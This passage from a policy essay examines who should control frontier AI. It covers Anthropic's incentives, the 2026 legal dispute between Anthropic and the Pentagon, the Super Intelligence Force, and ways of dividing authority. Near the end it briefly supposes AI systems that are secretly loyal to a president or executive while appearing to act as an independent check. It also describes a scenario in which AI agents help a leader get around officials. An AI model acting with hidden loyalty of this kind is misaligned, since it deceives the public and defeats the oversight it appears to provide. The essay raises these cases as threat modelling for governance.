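Anthropic could benefit from its own proposals. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public when he published the first essay. It had gone public by the time he published the second, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary in Hot Air. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's position.

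This does not show that Amodei is using safety as a pretext. Karpf is willing to assume that his concern is genuine, and The American Conservative grants that he may have some good intentions. Better evidence of bad faith would be internal messages dismissing the risks, or a company supporting a rule for its rivals and then abandoning it when the rule began to hurt its own business.

Some of Anthropic's positions are hard to explain as self-protection. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they followed the rules. A company seeking legal protection would normally ask for the opposite. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

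But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay, and the company treats its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Restraint can also benefit a company commercially. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, so that other companies will copy it to compete. Because this strategy is meant to make caution profitable, profit alone cannot show whether the caution is sincere.

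### Who should decide, and for how long

A small security company that competes with one of Glasswing's launch partners might apply for access to a Mythos model. If Anthropic refused, published criteria would let the company check whether it had met the requirements. Anthropic has published rules for its verification programme, which is better than OpenAI's approach of choosing alpha testers without explaining how. But criteria such as "adequate security" leave room for judgment, and Anthropic would be judging a competitor of its own partner.

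An appeal would help only if someone outside Anthropic heard it. A panel of security specialists with no financial tie to either company could examine the application in private and require Anthropic to give reasons. The panel would also need to reject dangerous applicants rather than simply favour wider access. Giving the decision to the government would remove Anthropic's commercial conflict of interest but might let an incumbent reward loyal companies.

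*Coordinated Pausing* raises the same question about slowdowns. It sets out four ways to make developers pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities: public pressure on each company, an agreement among them, a single auditor for several companies, or a legal requirement. An auditor or a law would leave the companies less discretion, but somebody would still have to choose the tests and judge the results.

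Payment and access can undermine an evaluator's independence. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture earns an average of $200 million a year from a company it is supposed to check. A public agency could instead collect fees from all developers and assign the evaluators. Evaluators also need enough access to do their checks. Zvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but had not given them the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

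Amodei's outline would require the government to follow a defined administrative process when blocking a model, which could give companies some protection against arbitrary decisions. His waiting period has a starting length, but an agency that could extend it without limit might keep a company's model idle for years. Turkey's government renewed its state of emergency seven times. Congress could cap the number of extensions, or require stronger evidence and wider approval for each successive extension, much as Ackerman proposed for emergencies.

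A fixed end date would work less well for access limits, because the danger does not end on a schedule. Developers could review the limits every few months and lift them when attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere. After that, the limits would do little to stop attacks but would still give the companies with access an advantage over everyone else.

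## Government control of frontier AI

Governments, rather than companies, could decide who gets access to frontier AI and how fast it is developed. A state can inspect a developer, fine it or forbid it to train a model, even if its executives object. But the officials who take control may be more dangerous than the executives, because they may already command soldiers, police and spies. The danger is greater if they can run the models as well as block them.

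### One project or several

The largest transfer of this kind would be a single national AI project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examine the case for merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expect such a merger to need heavy US government involvement.

A single project might be easier to protect from spies, who would have fewer places to attack. It could pool chips and researchers, and Western companies would no longer cut corners to beat one another. There would also be fewer projects that could each cause a disaster. If each of five projects had an independent 2 percent chance of causing one, for example, the chance that at least one did would be 9.6 percent.

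Each of these points has a reply. A government could perhaps secure several projects to the same standard, and a crash programme to beat China might employ as many people as the companies it replaced. Having several projects also makes it more likely that somebody finds a good safety method and shares it. A merger might increase the American lead over China and leave more time for caution, but it might also make China speed up, and bureaucracy could slow the project enough to remove the lead.

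In a summary for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power, and they think researchers should spend their time making either arrangement safer. They are firmer in their 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden, which advises governments to avoid centralisation unless other risks require it, and to build protections against coups into any plan for a single project. The exception for other risks is broad, because an official who wants a single project can always cite Chinese spies or an unsafe competitor.

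One company could come to dominate frontier AI even if the government refuses to create a national project. Forethought warns that rising costs could drive companies out, and that the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. The government might then face a private monopoly and see taking it over as the only way to check its power.

### How many people have to agree

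Suppose a leader wants AI developers to help him break the law, and the head of each project would independently agree with a probability of 20 percent. With one project, his chance of getting help is 20 percent. With three, his chance depends on what the developers who refuse can do. If any of them could expose or defeat the attempt, he needs all three to agree, and his chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If he needs only one, his chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent, because he has three people to ask.

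So having several projects helps against a power grab only if the developers who refuse to take part can still obstruct it. They are more likely to do so if their models are about as capable as the one the leader uses, and if the army and ministries use models from more than one company. The calculation also assumes that the three developers decide independently, which they would not if all relied on the same president for contracts and permits.

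Engineers, security staff and officials can refuse too, unless AI systems have replaced them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but AI systems take over their work, and judges under pressure from the president allow the plan.

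### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when one of several developers refuses the government. The main facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

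That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the same two bans. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

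Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

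Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

### Two laws and two rulings

In early March Hegseth made the designation formal, relying on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a separate court.

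| | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington |
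| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, blocked the government's measures in late March while the lawsuit went on, then ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the constitution's protection of free speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after it had taken two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. Michael's main concern was that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was using it, a claim the government had since backed away from. Lin also thought Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential made little sense if he believed the company might sabotage its own model.

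The judges in Washington were more cautious from the start, and in April they declined to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran.

In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating the product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority accepted a hearing after the government's decision rather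 than before it, because the government had needed to act quickly.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay.

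The two courts reached different conclusions about the designation mainly because of the wording of the laws, but they also read the government's motives differently. Lin thought the Pentagon's continued interest in a contract showed that it did not fear sabotage. Katsas thought the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating during years of public advocacy by Anthropic was a sign that it was not punishing the company's speech. In his view, the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms.

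Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' Pentagon work, but they do not let it stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The ban may still reach further in practice, because some contractors may be unsure whether it covers, for example, an accounting program built on Claude, and may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

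Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

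### A limit on abuse or a veto over elected government

Anthropic's supporters can argue that its two limits covered uses that matter in a power grab, since AI surveillance reduces a leader's need for informers and autonomous weapons reduce the need for soldiers. As Amodei argued about surveillance, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection where the law has not caught up with AI.

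The contractual limits were a weak safeguard, though. Anthropic could not see how the department used the military version of Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms. It would have had to rely on officials to honour the contract or on someone to report a breach. A refusal trained into the model is stronger because it depends on neither, but the Washington judges treated such refusals as a supply-chain risk.

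The opposing argument is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier could decide which lawful operations its models would support, commanders might find a capability missing when they needed it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei replies that the limits concern broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

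How close Anthropic came to having a veto depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal could not stop the department from doing anything lawful, and the ban on contractors' unrelated business was hard to justify. But Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Replacing Claude evidently took time, and depending on one supplier gave the department more reason to worry about Anthropic's conditions.

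One company's refusal also does limited good, because a government that wants AI for surveillance can ask another company. Anthropic's ban therefore protects Americans only from surveillance with Claude. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and every agency, and it would address the complaint that a private company was making the decision.

None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans unlawfully or to use weapons against them. A department may want the right to every lawful use to avoid negotiating each one. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned why officials punished Anthropic, not what they meant to do with Claude. Anthropic's two limits on its own product also don't show that it wanted to control military policy. Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but according to the court,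 the company had insisted on much less in the negotiations.

The Washington ruling could still affect safeguards against power grabs. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups. A future defence secretary might call that training a manipulation of the product and remove the supplier. He would have to claim that the model was refusing something the contract allowed, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would not cover a coup. But his department would be the first to decide what the contract allowed, and judges might not review that decision for months. This is conjecture, and a rehearing could narrow the law before anyone tries it.

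### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It therefore gives the government no new power over the companies and the public no way to enforce the companies' promises.

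Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, heads the force. The post also names as leaders Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Michael from the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

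Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend federal action. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) describes it as looking for better ways to respond under existing authority. A post by the president cannot create new regulatory powers, but the force's leaders keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and Michael's department buys from them.

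The post says the force will be in contact with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, but mentions no role for Congress, a court or an independent auditor in reviewing its work. Michael's membership also raises a question of fairness, because he negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that called it a security risk, and now helps to coordinate policy towards the whole industry, including Anthropic's competitors. He may treat all the companies alike, but nobody outside the president's chain of command has the job of checking whether he does.

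Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that Trump has also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". The definition may never be used in regulation. But if Congress or an agency later used it to decide which models need permission, the people who wrote it would have helped decide which companies the rules covered.

### Security controls that divide power

In *Locked Down*, an essay from August 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that control of AI was already moving towards the intelligence agencies. Two months later, Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Leicht expects the state to bring frontier AI under tight security control, much as earlier states took over tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He thinks the dangers are real enough that officials will not leave frontier models in private hands.

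States were too weak to control the printing press, and they later failed to restrict strong encryption because it was too hard to contain. Leicht considers AI much easier to control because it needs large data centres, advanced chips and enormous investment, and because AI companies depend on the government's goodwill. A government with the best AI could also use it to monitor chips, watch developers who are catching up and extend its own lead. Its control over AI might then become self-entrenching, although nobody has yet tested whether a government could maintain it.

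He expects this to begin without any new law. Officials tell developers they would like a say in decisions that affect security, and the developers agree, partly out of real concern and partly out of fear of something worse. For example, before accepting the release of the model Fable 5, the administration put Anthropic through several rounds of negotiation over its safeguards. An informal arrangement is quick, but it has no statutory limits. A company that thinks officials have gone too far may have no formal decision to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic had one in March.

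Leicht describes most of the steps so far as hurried reactions that often get partly reversed, and he does not think officials are plotting to seize power. Since he expects tight control anyway, he wants its designers to divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. This advice would be useful even for much milder controls, though someone who doubts that lockdown is inevitable might object that planning for it makes it more likely.

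Dividing control among agencies does little to check a leader they all answer to. Iraq's intelligence services all reported to Saddam, so they protected him rather than the public. The Super Intelligence Force likewise brings several agencies together under one president. A civilian agency would be a better check if it also had to report to Congress, or if the president could not dismiss its head for an unwelcome finding.

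Legislators can settle in advance questions that a general or a chief executive would otherwise decide. Congress could ban certain kinds of AI surveillance, or state whether a safety restriction counts as manipulating a product. Legislators need their own experts to do this, so Forethought wants technical staff in the legislature as well as the executive branch. But legislators may still decline to act against a president of their own party.

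Courts can act quickly, as Judge Lin did when she blocked the measures against Anthropic within three weeks of its lawsuit. But the judges in Washington left the measures before them in place, and both final rulings took more than five months. Someone using advanced AI to seize power might need much less time. Judges also have to apply the law as the legislature wrote it, and the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" was enough to produce opposite results.

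*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes spreading authority still more widely, through a federal system in which the public, the state, businesses and AI systems check one another. It treats advanced AI as a separate actor because AI already makes decisions that shape people's lives, but it does not claim that AI is a person. Having more centres of authority would make it harder for one official to capture them all. Including AI systems among them is riskier, because systems secretly loyal to a president or chief executive would serve that person while appearing to be an independent check.

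Dividing authority also slows the response to a real attack, so stopping a model could require fewer approvals than using its restricted capabilities. A single agency could be allowed to pause a model for perhaps a week if it suspected the model was helping an attack, and the pause would then end unless a court extended it. Using the restricted capabilities would need approval from that agency, a second agency with a separate chain of command, and a legislative committee that included the opposition. An official could still misuse the power to pause against a company he disliked, but he would need a court's approval to continue beyond the initial period.
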